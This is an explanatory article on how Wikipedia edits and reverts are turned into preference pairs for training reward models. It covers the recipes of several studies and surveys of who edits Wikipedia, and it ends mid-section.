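# Wikipedia's editors and rules as the source of values in reward models trained on edits

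## What is a reward model trained on Wikipedia edits?

A reward model is a program that takes in a text and returns a single number scoring how good it is. Developers use it to train a second model, which writes answers for the reward model to score. The training procedure then adjusts the second model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is a central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that became widely known with ChatGPT. The technique exists because some qualities, such as whether a paragraph is fair, are much harder to test for in code than whether a sum is correct.

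Companies usually train reward models by paying people to compare answers. A rater reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and the reward model learns to predict the marks. Wikipedia is a free source of similar comparisons. Volunteers write and correct the encyclopedia in more than 300 language editions, and the site keeps the versions they replace. When one editor replaces another's wording, the two versions look like a comparison someone has already made. A score learned from such comparisons is an edit-derived reward.

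### How preference pairs become scores

The training data consist of preference pairs: two versions of a text, one labelled better than the other. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives the standard training rule from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every text i has a hidden positive strength p_i, and that a judge prefers text i to text j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r turns this into

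P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any gap between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then lowers, on average over all the pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the preferred text scores 3 and the rejected one scores 2. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a judge would pick the preferred text. The loss, using the natural logarithm, is 0.31. Equal scores give a 50% chance and a loss of 0.69. If the scores are swapped, the gap is −1, the predicted chance falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31.

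A developer usually takes an existing language model and adds a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into a single number, the score. Training on each pair adjusts the model's weights to raise the labelled winner's score relative to the loser's. Most developers go through the pairs only once, to keep the model from fitting quirks of the examples.

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so a score has meaning only relative to the score of another text. The formula also has no term for who did the judging. If the same two texts appear in a hundred pairs, with 73 labelled one way and 27 the other, the average loss is lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1. A hundred people who were each a little unsure would produce that gap, and so would two groups that firmly disagreed. Either way, the minority's labels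 count as noise around one hidden strength.

### Revisions, edit summaries and reverts

Every time an editor saves a page, Wikipedia's software stores the new version, called a revision, and keeps the earlier ones. Editors of the English edition save more than 3 million revisions a month, according to *Edisum* (Šakota, Johnson and colleagues, 2024). Alongside the text, the database stores a revision number, the time, the page and the editor's account name. For unregistered editors, who edit without a permanent account, it stored an IP address throughout the period studied in *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (Tran, Hill and colleagues, 2019), which was 2007 to 2018.

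It also holds the edit summary, a short note in which an editor says what an edit does and why. The summary is the natural place to look for the reason behind a label, but it often doesn't give one. Šakota and colleagues had two people code the summaries of 100 edits from August 2023. Depending on whether one coder's judgment was enough or both had to agree, 75 to 86 of the summaries described what had changed, 26 to 46 gave a reason, and 23 to 46 were misleading, mostly because they were vague or covered only part of the edit. More than 500,000 edits to English articles that month had no summary.

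A revert is an edit that undoes an earlier edit and restores a previous revision. Wikipedia's help page *Help:Reverting* describes several ways to make one. Editors can paste the old wording back by hand, or click "undo", which removes a chosen edit and tries to keep the later ones. Administrators, and other editors who have been given the right, can also use "rollback", which removes all the latest consecutive edits by the same person in one click. They can do this without looking at the difference between the two versions. Rollback's automatic edit summary names the person whose edits were removed and the person whose version was restored, but gives no reason. Other reverts may also often lack a stated reason. Tran and colleagues examined 4,972 reverts of edits made through Tor, a network that hides a user's IP address, and found that 57% had no summary from the person reverting. Wikipedia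 tries to block Tor users, so the share for ordinary reverts may well differ.

The easiest kind of revert for a computer to find is the identity revert, which returns a page to the exact text of an earlier revision. Programs find these reverts by comparing checksums, short strings calculated from each revision's text. Identical texts always give identical checksums. *Detection*, part of the documentation for the common research tool mwreverts, gives the example of a page whose four revisions have the checksums aaa, bbb, aaa and ccc. The third revision matches the first, so it reverted the second and restored the first. By default, the tool looks back at most 15 revisions.

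Matching checksums finds most reverts but misses those where an editor restores the old text and changes something else before saving, or removes only part of an edit. According to *Research:Revert* on Wikimedia's research wiki, a 2007 study estimated that this method finds 94% of reverts, while a later study found 12% more reverts by comparing the texts themselves.

False positives are the greater problem for anyone building preference pairs. *Research:Revert* cites a 2017 study in which 6% of identity reverts were empty cases, such as a return to a blank page. Another 9% were people undoing their own work, and 11% were part of edit wars, in which editors repeatedly override one another. If those groups do not overlap, about a quarter of identity reverts do not show one person's settled rejection of another's text. Wikipedia's records of reverts also contain mistakes. In January 2026, a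 contributor to *Evaluate Time to Revert data in the datalake*, a thread on the developers' task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator, reported that a standard edit-history table was counting page moves as reverts because a move creates a revision with unchanged text. On one page, three months of edits had been marked as reverted because checksums were missing.

The definition of a revert can change what a reward model learns from an edit war. In 2020, when developers were designing a tag for reverted edits in Wikipedia's software, one of them described a case in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Choose the definition of a "reverted" edit*. Alice writes a version, Bob replaces it, and then each restores their own text twice, with Bob coming last. If every revert yields a preference pair, each text is preferred in two pairs, and the loss is lowest when the two texts score the same. Tran and colleagues count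 a revert only if nobody reverts it in turn. Under their definition, only Bob's last revert counts, so the dataset has one pair, with his text preferred.

A colleague in the Wikimedia Phabricator thread argued that a revert is not "a judgment about good or bad, just a reversion of text". That seems right about the tag, but the help page warns editors that reverting "rejects the contributions of another editor", which fairly describes most reverts. Still, whoever builds the dataset is responsible for inferring from a revert that the old text is better.

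Builders can also judge an edit by whether it lasts. *HelloFresh* (2024), a test of language models on editorial decisions, counts an edit as accepted only if the paragraph it touched stays unchanged through at least 2 + L/10 unrelated edits to the article, where L is the number of paragraphs. In an article of 40 paragraphs, that means six edits. This rule catches rejections made by rewriting, which checksums miss. But it treats a lack of changes as approval, even though the editors who made the other edits may never have read the paragraph.

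### One pair, built by hand

Take an invented architect, Ilse Varga, whose article says when she left a firm.

| Revision | Editor | Sentence in the article | Edit summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Varga left the firm in 2019. (Cites a trade magazine.) | Add career details |
| 2 | B | Varga's partners forced her out in 2019 after a bitter quarrel. (No citation.) | None |
| 3 | C | Varga left the firm in 2019. (Cites a trade magazine.) | Remove unsourced claim about a living person |

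Revision 3 has the same checksum as revision 1, so the program labels it an identity revert. In the resulting preference pair, A's sentence is the preferred text and B's is the rejected text, with the rest of the article as context. Suppose an untrained reward model happens to score detailed text higher, and gives A's sentence 1.2 and B's 1.7. The gap, A's score minus B's, is −0.5, and the loss is 0.97. Training raises A's score and lowers B's, and when the gap reaches 1, the loss is down to 0.31.

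If the builder had ignored the revert and treated every newer revision as an improvement, B's edit would have produced a pair favouring B's sentence, C's edit would have produced a pair favouring A's, and the two would have cancelled out.

What the model can learn from this pair is less clear. A's sentence is shorter, blames nobody, has no emotional adjective, and includes a citation, unless the builder stripped it out. Any of these differences would explain the label, and the loss does not distinguish between them. C's stated reason was the missing source, which is a fact about the world outside the two sentences, so a reward model that is given only the sentences cannot check it.

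### Four parties behind one label

One way to find out who judged A's sentence to be better is to vary each party's contribution in turn and see whether the pair would change.

Editor A wrote the surviving text before B's sentence existed, so A did not compare the two. A's word choices still become part of the pair. A wrote "left" where "resigned" would also have worked, C restored "left" without having to think about it, and training now raises the score of a sentence that contains it. If A had written "resigned", the preferred text would contain that word instead, and the label would be just as definite.

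Editor C, who rejected B's text, is the only one of the four editors who may have seen both sentences. If C had missed the edit or found a source for it, B's sentence might still be there. A patroller, an editor who checks recent edits and reverts those judged bad, might have used rollback without comparing the wording.

C was also applying a rule that other people had written. Under Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons, editors must immediately remove contentious claims about a living person that have no good source, whether the claims are flattering or damaging. Anyone who adds or restores such a claim has the burden of evidence. Even if C had worked at the same firm and knew about the quarrel, the policy would still require the revert. So the label can contradict what the person who produced it privately believes. The policy also covers wording. It gives the example "John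 Doe had a messy divorce from Jane Doe", where editors should drop "messy" even when reliable sources cover the divorce. By the same reasoning, a well-sourced quarrel could stay in Varga's article, but editors would probably have to remove "bitter".

The labels also depend on what has been published elsewhere. Wikipedia's verifiability policy bases content on previously published information "rather than editors' beliefs, opinions, experiences", and it ranks academic work, textbooks, established publishers and reputable newspapers far above blogs and self-published books. If two national newspapers had reported the quarrel at the architecture firm in 2019, B could have cited them and C would have had no grounds for calling the claim unsourced. The label might then have been reversed, even with the same editors and the same rule, so a news editor's decision not to cover a dispute can affect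 what the reward model learns.

These people leave uneven traces. The revision history gives account names for A and C, but those names don't reveal a person's country, age or politics. The people who wrote the policy appear only if the edit summary mentions their rule, which C's does loosely and many do not. The newspapers that printed nothing leave no trace. People chose between the two sentences about Ilse Varga, though nobody hired them as raters. The Bradley-Terry loss takes only the two texts and a label, so it uses no information about who those people were.

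## How have Wikipedia edits been turned into training data?

The best-documented use of edits to train a reward model is in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, December 2021). Good human comparisons are expensive, so the researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted reward models that could learn from fewer of them. They added a training stage called preference model pre-training. A language model first learns to predict ordinary text. It then trains as a reward model on millions of free preference pairs from the web, and finally on the few thousand or tens of thousands of pairs specific to the task.

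The free training pairs came from three sites: Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums (5.8 million pairs), Wikipedia (1.4 million) and Reddit (1.1 million). On Stack Exchange and Reddit, the better text was mainly the one with more upvotes, so each label combines the votes of many readers, while a Wikipedia label is based on what one editor did.

### Reverted vandalism as a preference pair

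Askell and colleagues started from the public download of Wikipedia's full edit history. They picked out edits whose summaries said the editor was reverting suspected vandalism, looking for cases where the revert had come quickly. For each one, they took the page before and after the revert and labelled the restored version as better. They kept only the sections that the revert had changed and made a separate pair from each. Then they stripped out hyperlinks, citations, data tables and image placeholders, and dropped sections such as bibliographies. The model's input was a page title, a section title and the section's text. They set aside another 14,000 pairs for testing.

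The choice of summaries largely determines which edits enter the training data. Editor C's revert in the Ilse Varga example would not qualify, because C's summary did not mention vandalism. Most disputes about emphasis, tone or the quality of a source would also be missing, unless one side called the other a vandal. Askell and colleagues describe vandalism as including edits meant to be misleading, counterfactual or irrelevant to the page. Nearly any reader would reject most of those edits, so the recipe brings in few contested values.

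Still, the only evidence that an edit was vandalism is the reverting editor's suspicion. Sometimes no human suspected vandalism, since Wikipedia also has bots that revert apparent vandalism. The researchers describe removing bots' comments from the Reddit data but mention no such step for Wikipedia.

Splitting pages into sections changes a group of editors' decision weight, which is its share of the recorded decisions. If a vandal damages five sections and a patroller restores them all with one click, the dataset gains five pairs from that click. Stripping citations can make the two texts in a pair identical. If an editor's only change was to restore a deleted source, the model is trained to find a difference that is no longer there.

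### From comparing texts to sorting them

Before training, the researchers turned each pair of texts into two pairs, a step they call binarisation. Suppose A is the restored section and B the vandalised one. They made two copies of each text, one starting with the word GOOD and the other with BAD, and trained the model to score "GOOD: A" above "BAD: A", and "BAD: B" above "GOOD: B". None of the new pairs compares A directly with B.

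That changes what the model learns. Write g(x) for the gap between the two scores of the same text, r(GOOD: x) − r(BAD: x). The loss on the two new pairs adds up to

loss = −log σ(g(A)) − log σ(−g(B)).

This is the standard loss for a program that sorts items into two piles. Unlike an ordinary Bradley-Terry score, g has a natural zero: a positive value means that the text looks more like a restored section than a vandalised one. For a model flexible enough to fit the data perfectly, the loss is lowest at

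g(x) = log( p_restored(x) / p_vandalised(x) ),

where the two p's are the frequencies of text x in each pile. A text that is nine times as common among restored sections gets log 9, or about 2.2. A text that is equally common in both gets 0.

So in this setup g measures how unlike vandalism a text is. Two clean paragraphs about a politician, one fair and one subtly slanted, may both be very unlike vandalism, and the training pairs would then do little to make the model score the fair one higher.

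Binarisation led to higher average accuracy on the later tasks than training on the original pairs. The gain was 5 percentage points when the model then trained on 500 task-specific pairs, and 2 points with 5,000. Some of the researchers had not expected this. Their explanation is that a model trained on rankings learns a detailed order of better and worse, then has to unlearn parts of it when the next task uses a different order.

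They tested the idea on 676 meaningless symbols, each a pair of capital letters, which they put in an arbitrary order. Some models trained first on a scrambled version of that order and then on the correct one. The scrambled versions were made by swapping symbols at random 10, 40, 160 or 640 times. The more scrambled the first order was, the more examples a model needed to learn the correct one, and beyond a certain amount of scrambling, models did worse than if they had skipped the first stage. The task is artificial, but it suggests how inherited values could cause problems. Preferences from an early, free dataset can persist into later training and interfere with it, at least while the later data are scarce.

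Askell and colleagues made one more addition that matters for Wikipedia. Alongside the preference loss they used an ordinary language-modelling loss, which rewards the model for predicting the better text word by word:

total loss = λ × preference loss + μ × language-modelling loss,

with λ and μ both set to 1. The reward model therefore also learned to write restored Wikipedia sections. In a test on the Reddit data, the preference loss alone helped when the later task had few examples, but with more it did worse than skipping the stage. Language modelling alone made little difference. The combination beat both, and the researchers report similar patterns with their other datasets.

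They suspect that a model trained only to tell texts apart relies on trivial features such as length or the frequency of certain words. This could happen with vandalism. If many vandals delete most of a section, a model that always prefers the longer text will get a large share of the pairs right.

### What transferred from Wikipedia alone?

The experiments used seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). After the extra stage, the researchers trained each model further on one of several tasks and measured its accuracy on held-out examples. One task was to predict which of two summaries trained workers preferred. Another, HellaSwag, was to identify the most sensible continuation of a described event. Five more came from a collection of ethics questions covering commonsense morality, duty, justice, virtue and how pleasant a situation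 would be.

Most of the detailed results are for the mixture of all three sites. Wikipedia made up about 17% of the mixture's 8.3 million pairs, and Stack Exchange about 70%. With 500 task-specific pairs, the mixture clearly helped models above roughly a billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 task-specific pairs, these larger models still gained, but less.

The evidence for Wikipedia alone is thinner. Askell and colleagues found that each of the three sources, used separately, helped on a range of tasks, and that the benefit seemed to grow with model size. They plot the Wikipedia-only gains for the 52-billion-parameter model but give no figures in the text. Results for the mixture mostly reflect Stack Exchange, and Askell and colleagues did not test the mixture without Wikipedia to measure its contribution.

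The Wikipedia-only gains still show that something general carried over, because vandalism has little to do with summarising posts or judging whether an action is fair. But these tests measure how quickly a model learns labels that other people wrote, such as the workers who compared summaries, not whether it ends up preferring what Wikipedia's editors prefer. The study also did not use the reward model to train a second model to write text that scored well.

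### Datasets that treat the newer text as better

Other researchers kept the edits that survived. In the largest example, *PEER*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022) at Meta built a language model that takes a paragraph and an instruction and produces an edited paragraph. Although PEER is a writing model with no score to maximise, its training data embody the same kind of judgement, with the text after an edit as the target and the text before it as what needs changing.

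They started from a February 2022 copy of English Wikipedia and discarded every edit that was later reverted, was made by a bot, touched more than two paragraphs, or cited a web page they could no longer find. About 7 million edits remained for training. Unlike Askell and colleagues, they kept citations and gave the model up to three documents for each edit, taken from the article's own sources where possible.

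Askell and colleagues built their dataset from explicit rejections, whereas Schick and colleagues discarded the rejected edits and learned from the rest. The remaining edits reflect a much wider range of decisions. Correcting a date, softening an adjective and adding a paragraph of criticism all count as improvements if nobody reverts them. Some of these edits survived only because nobody checked them. Others are updates to sentences that were fine until the world changed. A preference pair made from an update would train a reward model to score the old wording as worse, when it was only out of date.

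There is some evidence that models trained on Wikipedia edits pick up Wikipedia's idea of neutrality. PEER was tested on the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, a set of sentences from which Wikipedia editors had removed biased wording. Told to make the sentences neutral, the 3-billion-parameter PEER model matched the editors' version exactly 31.9% of the time, compared with 0.7% for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. Exact matching gives no credit for neutralising a sentence in another reasonable way, so the gap reflects how closely PEER had learned Wikipedia's approach more than which model is better at neutrality.

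Documents also helped PEER, which reproduced the editor's exact result on ordinary Wikipedia edits 23.1% of the time with them and 19.8% without. Part of that gain may be artificial, because the researchers used the finished text to find relevant documents and passages, which would be impossible in real use. Still, a gain from documents is consistent with the Varga example, where the reason for the revert was what had or had not been published.

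Shu, Luo and colleagues (2023) at Google used the same idea on a smaller scale in *RewriteLM* to collect examples of substantial rewriting. They dropped edits whose summaries contained words such as "revert" or "vandalism", edits that changed only formatting, and passages of one or two sentences. They then used a program that checks whether one text follows from another to remove most examples where the old and new versions disagreed or one said something the other did not. The remaining edits mainly reflect choices about wording, with few decisions about which facts belong in an article.

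Wikipedia's editors influenced what *RewriteLM*'s writing model imitated, but Shu and colleagues used their own fixed rules to train its reward model. They had language models produce rewrites and scored each one 1 or 0. To pass, a rewrite had to change enough of the text while preserving its meaning. If the instruction was to shorten the text, the result could be at most 60% as long as the original; if it was to elaborate, the result had to be at least twice as long. They then trained the reward model, which had already learned from general preference data, on pairs of passing and failing rewrites.

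*StRE*, an earlier project, gave every edit a grade according to how much of it lasted. Sarkar, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *StRE*, compared an article just before edit k, just after it, and after ℓ further edits. If v_k is the article after edit k, and d counts the characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into another, the quality of the edit is

q = [ d(v_(k−1), v_(k+ℓ)) − d(v_k, v_(k+ℓ)) ] / d(v_(k−1), v_k).

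An edit that survives intact scores 1, and one that has been completely undone scores −1. The researchers averaged each edit's score over the next ten revisions, or over all of them if there were fewer than ten, and called the edit damaging if the average was below zero. If other people's changes are all elsewhere in the article, an edit that lasts for three of the next ten revisions before someone removes it averages (3 − 7)/10 = −0.4, so it is damaging. One that lasts for six averages 0.2 and counts as good, even though it was also removed.

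Sarkar and colleagues chose this measure partly because people in edit wars revert good edits too. It doesn't really avoid the problem, because the labels still depend on who holds out. In the edit war between Alice and Bob, where each keeps restoring their own text, Bob's edits are labeled good and Alice's restorations damaging if Bob's last version stays up long enough.

The *StRE* dataset covers 21.8 million edits to about 32,000 pages related to computer science, and the formula marks 6.1 million of them, or 28%, as damaging. A model given only the old and new sentences predicted these labels well, averaging between 0.87 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect, on pages about people, technologies, concepts and companies. The researchers split each page's edits at random, so if the same vandalism appeared twice, the model may have trained on one copy and been tested on the other.

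The same revert can therefore mean quite different things, depending on who builds the dataset. Here is what would happen to C's removal of the quarrel from the Varga article, leaving aside the limits on topic and length:

| Recipe | What counts as better | C's revert |
|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | The text restored after suspected vandalism | Absent, because C gave another reason |
| Schick and colleagues | The text after an edit that nobody reverted | Can stay, with A's sentence as the target; B's own edit goes |
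| Shu and colleagues | A rewrite that keeps the meaning | Probably absent, because it removes B's claim |
| Sarkar and colleagues | An edit that mostly survives the next ten revisions | Good if it lasts, which makes B's edit damaging |

### Why edit summaries make a fragile filter

Askell and colleagues used edit summaries to choose edits, while Schick and colleagues and Shu and colleagues used them to reject edits. All three approaches depend on editors writing useful summaries, but Šakota and colleagues found that many edits have no summary and many summaries are too vague to rely on. A vandalism revert with a blank summary never enters Askell and colleagues' dataset, but it can enter the other two as an ordinary improvement if the filter relies on summaries alone.

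In Šakota and colleagues' sample of 25 edits from each of four groups, the coders found 40% to 64% of unregistered editors' summaries misleading, compared with 12% to 32% of experienced editors' summaries. The groups are small, but the difference is large enough to matter. A builder who keeps only edits with clear summaries will end up with a larger share of experienced editors' decisions. Šakota and colleagues went further and excluded editors with fewer than 30 edits from their own training data.

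Keyword lists also remove some edits by accident. Schick and colleagues removed every edit whose summary contained two opening square brackets, because such summaries usually come from software. But people also use double square brackets to write links on Wikipedia, including links to its policies. Earlier research cited by Šakota and colleagues found that editors are more likely to invoke a policy as they gain experience, so the filter probably removes many of the edits in which experienced editors named the rule they were enforcing. The list also includes the letters "pic", to catch edits about pictures. If the program matches those letters anywhere, even inside a word, it also removes an edit with the summary "cut off-topic paragraph".

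The two keywords that Shu and colleagues give as examples, "revert" and "vandalism", have the reverse problem. When an editor clicks "undo", Wikipedia's software offers a summary that begins "Undid revision", which a filter with only those two words would let through.

How a dataset handles repeated edit summaries also affects whose decisions count most. Many patrollers use tools that write the same summary every time. Askell and colleagues' method benefits from this because standard phrases are easy to find. Schick and colleagues instead removed some of the edits with very common summaries, which reduces the influence of editors who use these tools.

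Both writing projects tried to repair bad summaries by having a model write new ones. The new summaries give cleaner instructions, and in PEER's case they raised the average score on editing tests from 42.0 to 43.6, but the model can't recover a reason that isn't in the text. Šakota and colleagues' two coders judged whether a model could work out why an edit was made from the change alone, and they said yes for only 8 to 28 of the 100 edits. A reward model given two versions of a passage has the same difficulty, however carefully its builder chose the pairs.

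### Other free signals, 2024 to 2026

Searches of preprints posted since mid-2024 found no newer reward model trained on Wikipedia edits. A company could have trained one without publishing how, but the 2021 work remains the main public example. Researchers have also tried to get rewards from other things people do for their own reasons.

The closest parallel to training on Wikipedia edits comes from machine translation. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) argue that a translator's correction of a machine's draft is inherently a preference, because the translator saw the draft and set out to write something better. The same reasoning applies to a Wikipedia editor who rewrites a sentence to improve it, but less strongly to a revert, where the preferred text is older than the rejected one and the person restoring it may not have read either closely. Berger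 and colleagues got their best results by training a model first to imitate the corrections and then on the preferences, which is similar to Askell and colleagues' finding about combining the two losses. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) extends the idea to edits people make to text in practical use, treating each edit as a preference, an example to copy and a measure of the effort of editing.

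Conversations are a larger source. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on how people respond to a chatbot's answers. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. The researchers used another language model to sort messages by level of satisfaction, dropped the ambiguous ones, and kept about 186,000 examples. The reward model matched or beat conventional ones on several standard tests, though not all. It was more accurate when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users. If that carries over to Wikipedia, a million reverts by a few hundred patrollers would train a less accurate model than a million by a broad range of editors.

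People often complain when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues did not want those complaints to count against the refusals. They used a language model to find the complaints and change the labels, which affected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data. Without this step, the reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. The builders had overruled a real preference of the users, probably rightly. Anyone who relabels or drops a small class of Wikipedia reverts may be making an equally consequential choice.

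Other recent projects have combined several signals. *IdeaReward* (2026), which scores research ideas, was trained on 19,670 pairs drawn from peer reviews, citation counts and synthetic comparisons.

Researchers can also make preference pairs without anyone's reaction, by damaging good text on purpose. PEER came close to this in 2022, when one of its component models took finished text and predicted a possible earlier, less developed version. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, apply the approach to image captions. They take a caption from the web and change one detail, so that the red fence beside two brown horses becomes blue. The original is the preferred text and the altered copy is the rejected one.

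Their most useful experiment for understanding Wikipedia data compared kinds of damage. They divided the altered captions by whether an existing image-matching model could detect the change, and trained a reward model on each group. The two reward models scored about the same on a general benchmark, but differed by 6.4 percentage points at detecting descriptions of things that weren't in the picture. Cruder damage produced worse reward models. When the rejected text was the caption of another image, the model got 99% of its training pairs right but did worse on the benchmark than before training. When a language model wrote the rejected captions, the reward model learned to recognise differences of author, length and style, and scored below chance.

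Li and colleagues explain this with a density ratio like the one for restored and vandalised sections. The score reflects how different a text looks from the damaged text, with no separate term for how wrong it is. In the 2021 Wikipedia data, the damaged text came from vandals. A builder who wanted the reward to track fairness would need rejected passages that are unfair but otherwise well written, and edit summaries that mention suspected vandalism are a poor way to find them.

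## Who edits Wikipedia?

Judging by surveys, most of the people whose decisions become preference pairs are well-educated men in rich countries. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, collected the newest published figures in a survey of active editors in March and April 2024 (*Community Insights*). Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) reports that 80% of the editors who replied identified as men, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse, while 4% preferred not to say. The total exceeds 100% because people could choose several answers.

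Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps American and Canadian universities use Wikipedia editing as coursework, also reports that women make up 16% to 18% of editors in the United States. Only 3% of US editors are Black, compared with 14.2% of the population, and 3.2% are Hispanic, compared with 19.5%. Among the students and others in Wiki Education's own programmes, however, 58% were women in 2024. Most of them didn't start editing by chance in their free time, so the way people come to Wikipedia seems to have a large effect on who edits it.

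According to the Wikimedia Foundation's survey report *Community Insights/2018 Report/Contributors* (2018), 85% of contributors had some education beyond secondary school, and the median age was between 35 and 44. Nearly half (48.8%) lived in Western Europe, and 0.7% lived in Africa.

The Foundation sent out its next survey on 16 April 2026. Its planning page, *Community Insights 2026*, still lists the analysis as a future step.

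### Is the share of women rising?

In 2018, 90% of the contributors who gave a gender were men, 8.8% were women and 1% were non-binary. The reported share of women was 14% in 2024, but part of this rapid increase may come from differences in how the Foundation ran the surveys and reported the answers.

The 2018 percentages leave out people who did not state a gender, while the 2024 percentages include them. Leaving them out of the 2024 figures would raise the share of men from 80% to about 83%. For the first time, the 2018 sample also left out people who edit mainly in another language but sometimes in English. The share of contributors from the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries, rose from 64% to 81.1% in one year. The Wikimedia Foundation suggests that the new sampling may be the reason, which is more plausible than a sudden change in where editors live.

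The figures for English Wikipedia alone were 84.7% men, 13.6% women and 1.7% other, but they come from only 88 people, about 12 of them women. Even if those 88 had been drawn at random, the true share of women could plausibly have been from 8% to 22%, so a difference between the 13.6% and a later figure isn't enough to show a trend.

The more recent surveys agree. Wiki Education's *Diversifying Wikipedia's U.S. editors* quotes an earlier report from the same series, which found 80% men, 13% women and 4% gender diverse. The apparent jump therefore came between 2018 and that report. There may have been a real increase, but these numbers aren't enough to separate it from the effect of the changes in method.

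### How a survey can miss people

The Wikimedia Foundation surveys editors by emailing a sample of accounts. Until recently, editors had to respond to a first email before they received the survey in a second, according to the Foundation's *Community Insights 2025 Test*. The sample excludes people without an account, although their edits can still end up in a training dataset.

For the 2018 survey, the Foundation divided usernames into six groups by how many edits they had made in the previous six months. It then weighted the answers so that each project counted in proportion to its number of contributors. In its simplest form, the weight for a respondent from project s is

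weight = N_s / n_s,

where N_s is the number of contributors to the project and n_s is the number who answered. If 100 of a project's 10,000 contributors reply, each reply stands for 100 people.

This weighting corrects for low response rates across a whole project, but not among particular groups within it. If women on the German Wikipedia reply less often than men there, every reply still gets the same weight, so women are underrepresented in the results. The usual remedy is to weight replies by known characteristics of the population, such as age and gender. The Wikimedia Foundation says this would be ideal but that it couldn't do it because nobody has those figures for Wikipedia's editors. The survey's stated 2% margin of error doesn't account for this problem.

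In 2025 the Foundation considered showing survey invitations on the website, partly to get a better mix of respondents. It dropped the plan after a smaller survey of new editors, in which the system failed to log about 20% of responses. Most of the missing responses seemed to come from people using Firefox or an ad blocker. Without those records, the Foundation could not calculate response rates or weight respondents by how much they edit. For 2026 it kept email invitations but sent one message instead of two. This is easier for editors, but it is another change to account for when comparing the 2026 results with those from 2024.

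### Hill and Shaw's correction

Hill and Shaw (2013), in *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited*, found a way to estimate how many women a survey had missed. They used a 2008 survey for which the Foundation and the United Nations University at Maastricht had put an invitation on every Wikipedia page. It drew responses from 179,192 people, about 0.4% of visitors at the time. Of those who edited or had once edited, 12.7% were women, a figure newspapers repeated widely.

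A correction was possible because the survey had also asked readers. Of the adult readers in the United States who answered, 39.9% were women. Less than two months later, the Pew Research Center telephoned a representative sample of American adults, and 49.0% of those who used Wikipedia were women. Women were reading Wikipedia about as much as men but were less likely to fill in its survey.

A rough correction needs only a few lines of arithmetic. Divide the ratio of women to men in the web survey by the ratio in the phone survey:

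(39.9 / 60.1) / (49.0 / 51.0) = 0.69.

So a female reader was about 69% as likely to answer as a male reader. If the same holds for editors, their true ratio of women to men is (12.7 / 87.3) / 0.69 = 0.21, so women make up 17.4% of editors.

Hill and Shaw's method also adjusts for other differences between people who answered the web survey and people who didn't. They combined the American readers from both surveys and fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict who had taken the web survey. The predictors were age, gender, education, and whether someone was married, a parent, an immigrant or a student. With the other predictors held fixed, women's odds of having taken the web survey were about 0.73 times men's (e^(−0.31), from a coefficient of −0.31).

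The model gives every respondent an estimated probability of taking part, and Hill and Shaw weighted each editor by one divided by that probability. An editor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering stands for 1,000 people, and one with a 1 in 500 chance stands for 500. Reweighting raised the share of women from 17.8% to 22.7% among adult editors in the United States and from 12.7% to 16.1% among all editors. Some other corrections were larger:

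| Share who are | US readers, phone survey | US readers, web survey | All editors, uncorrected | All editors, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 49.0% | 39.9% | 12.7% | 16.1% |
| Married | 60.1% | 44.1% | 33.2% | 38.4% |
| Parents | 36.0% | 29.4% | 14.4% | 25.3% |
| Students | 17.7% | 29.9% | 47.7% | 40.3% |
| Immigrants | 10.1% | 14.4% | 8.2% | 7.4% |

The method assumes that the traits recorded in both surveys explain the difference between people who answer and people who don't. If some people skipped the survey because they were busy, and busy people also differ in ways neither survey recorded, the weights won't correct for that. The method also assumes that editors and readers decide whether to answer in the same way. The worldwide figure further assumes that the American pattern holds everywhere, which is hard to believe in full. People whose first language was Russian made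 up 24.3% of respondents, though the Russian edition had only 2.5% of Wikipedia's readers, and nobody could explain why.

The uncorrected 12.7% could even be too high, because women who keep editing despite obstacles may be unusually committed, and so more likely than male editors to answer a survey about Wikipedia. Hill and Shaw think this is less of a threat because the survey included people who had stopped editing, but they don't rule it out. I trust the direction of their correction for American readers more than the exact figure for the world.

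The same correction doesn't work on a survey of editors alone, because there are no readers to compare with an outside sample. If women still answered at 73% of men's rate, the 14% share of women in the 2024 survey would correspond to a true share of about 18%. But the old ratio may not apply, because the 2008 survey used a notice on a web page and the 2024 survey used email. The Signpost (2024), a newsletter by Wikipedia editors, looked at unweighted answers from a separate survey, which asked both readers and contributors, and found a somewhat more even balance of men and women than in the Foundation's surveys.

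In *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History*, Hill and Shaw (2020) reviewed later research and found a range of estimates of the gender gap, including some from better samples, but nothing that overturned the basic finding that most editors are men.

### Why a headcount is the wrong measure

A survey tries to count every active editor once. A dataset of edits counts a person once for each decision they made, so someone who reverts 5,000 edits has 5,000 times the influence of someone who reverts one. If group g has n_g editors, who each made d_g of the recorded decisions on average, its decision weight is

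decision weight of g = n_g × d_g / (sum of n × d over all groups).

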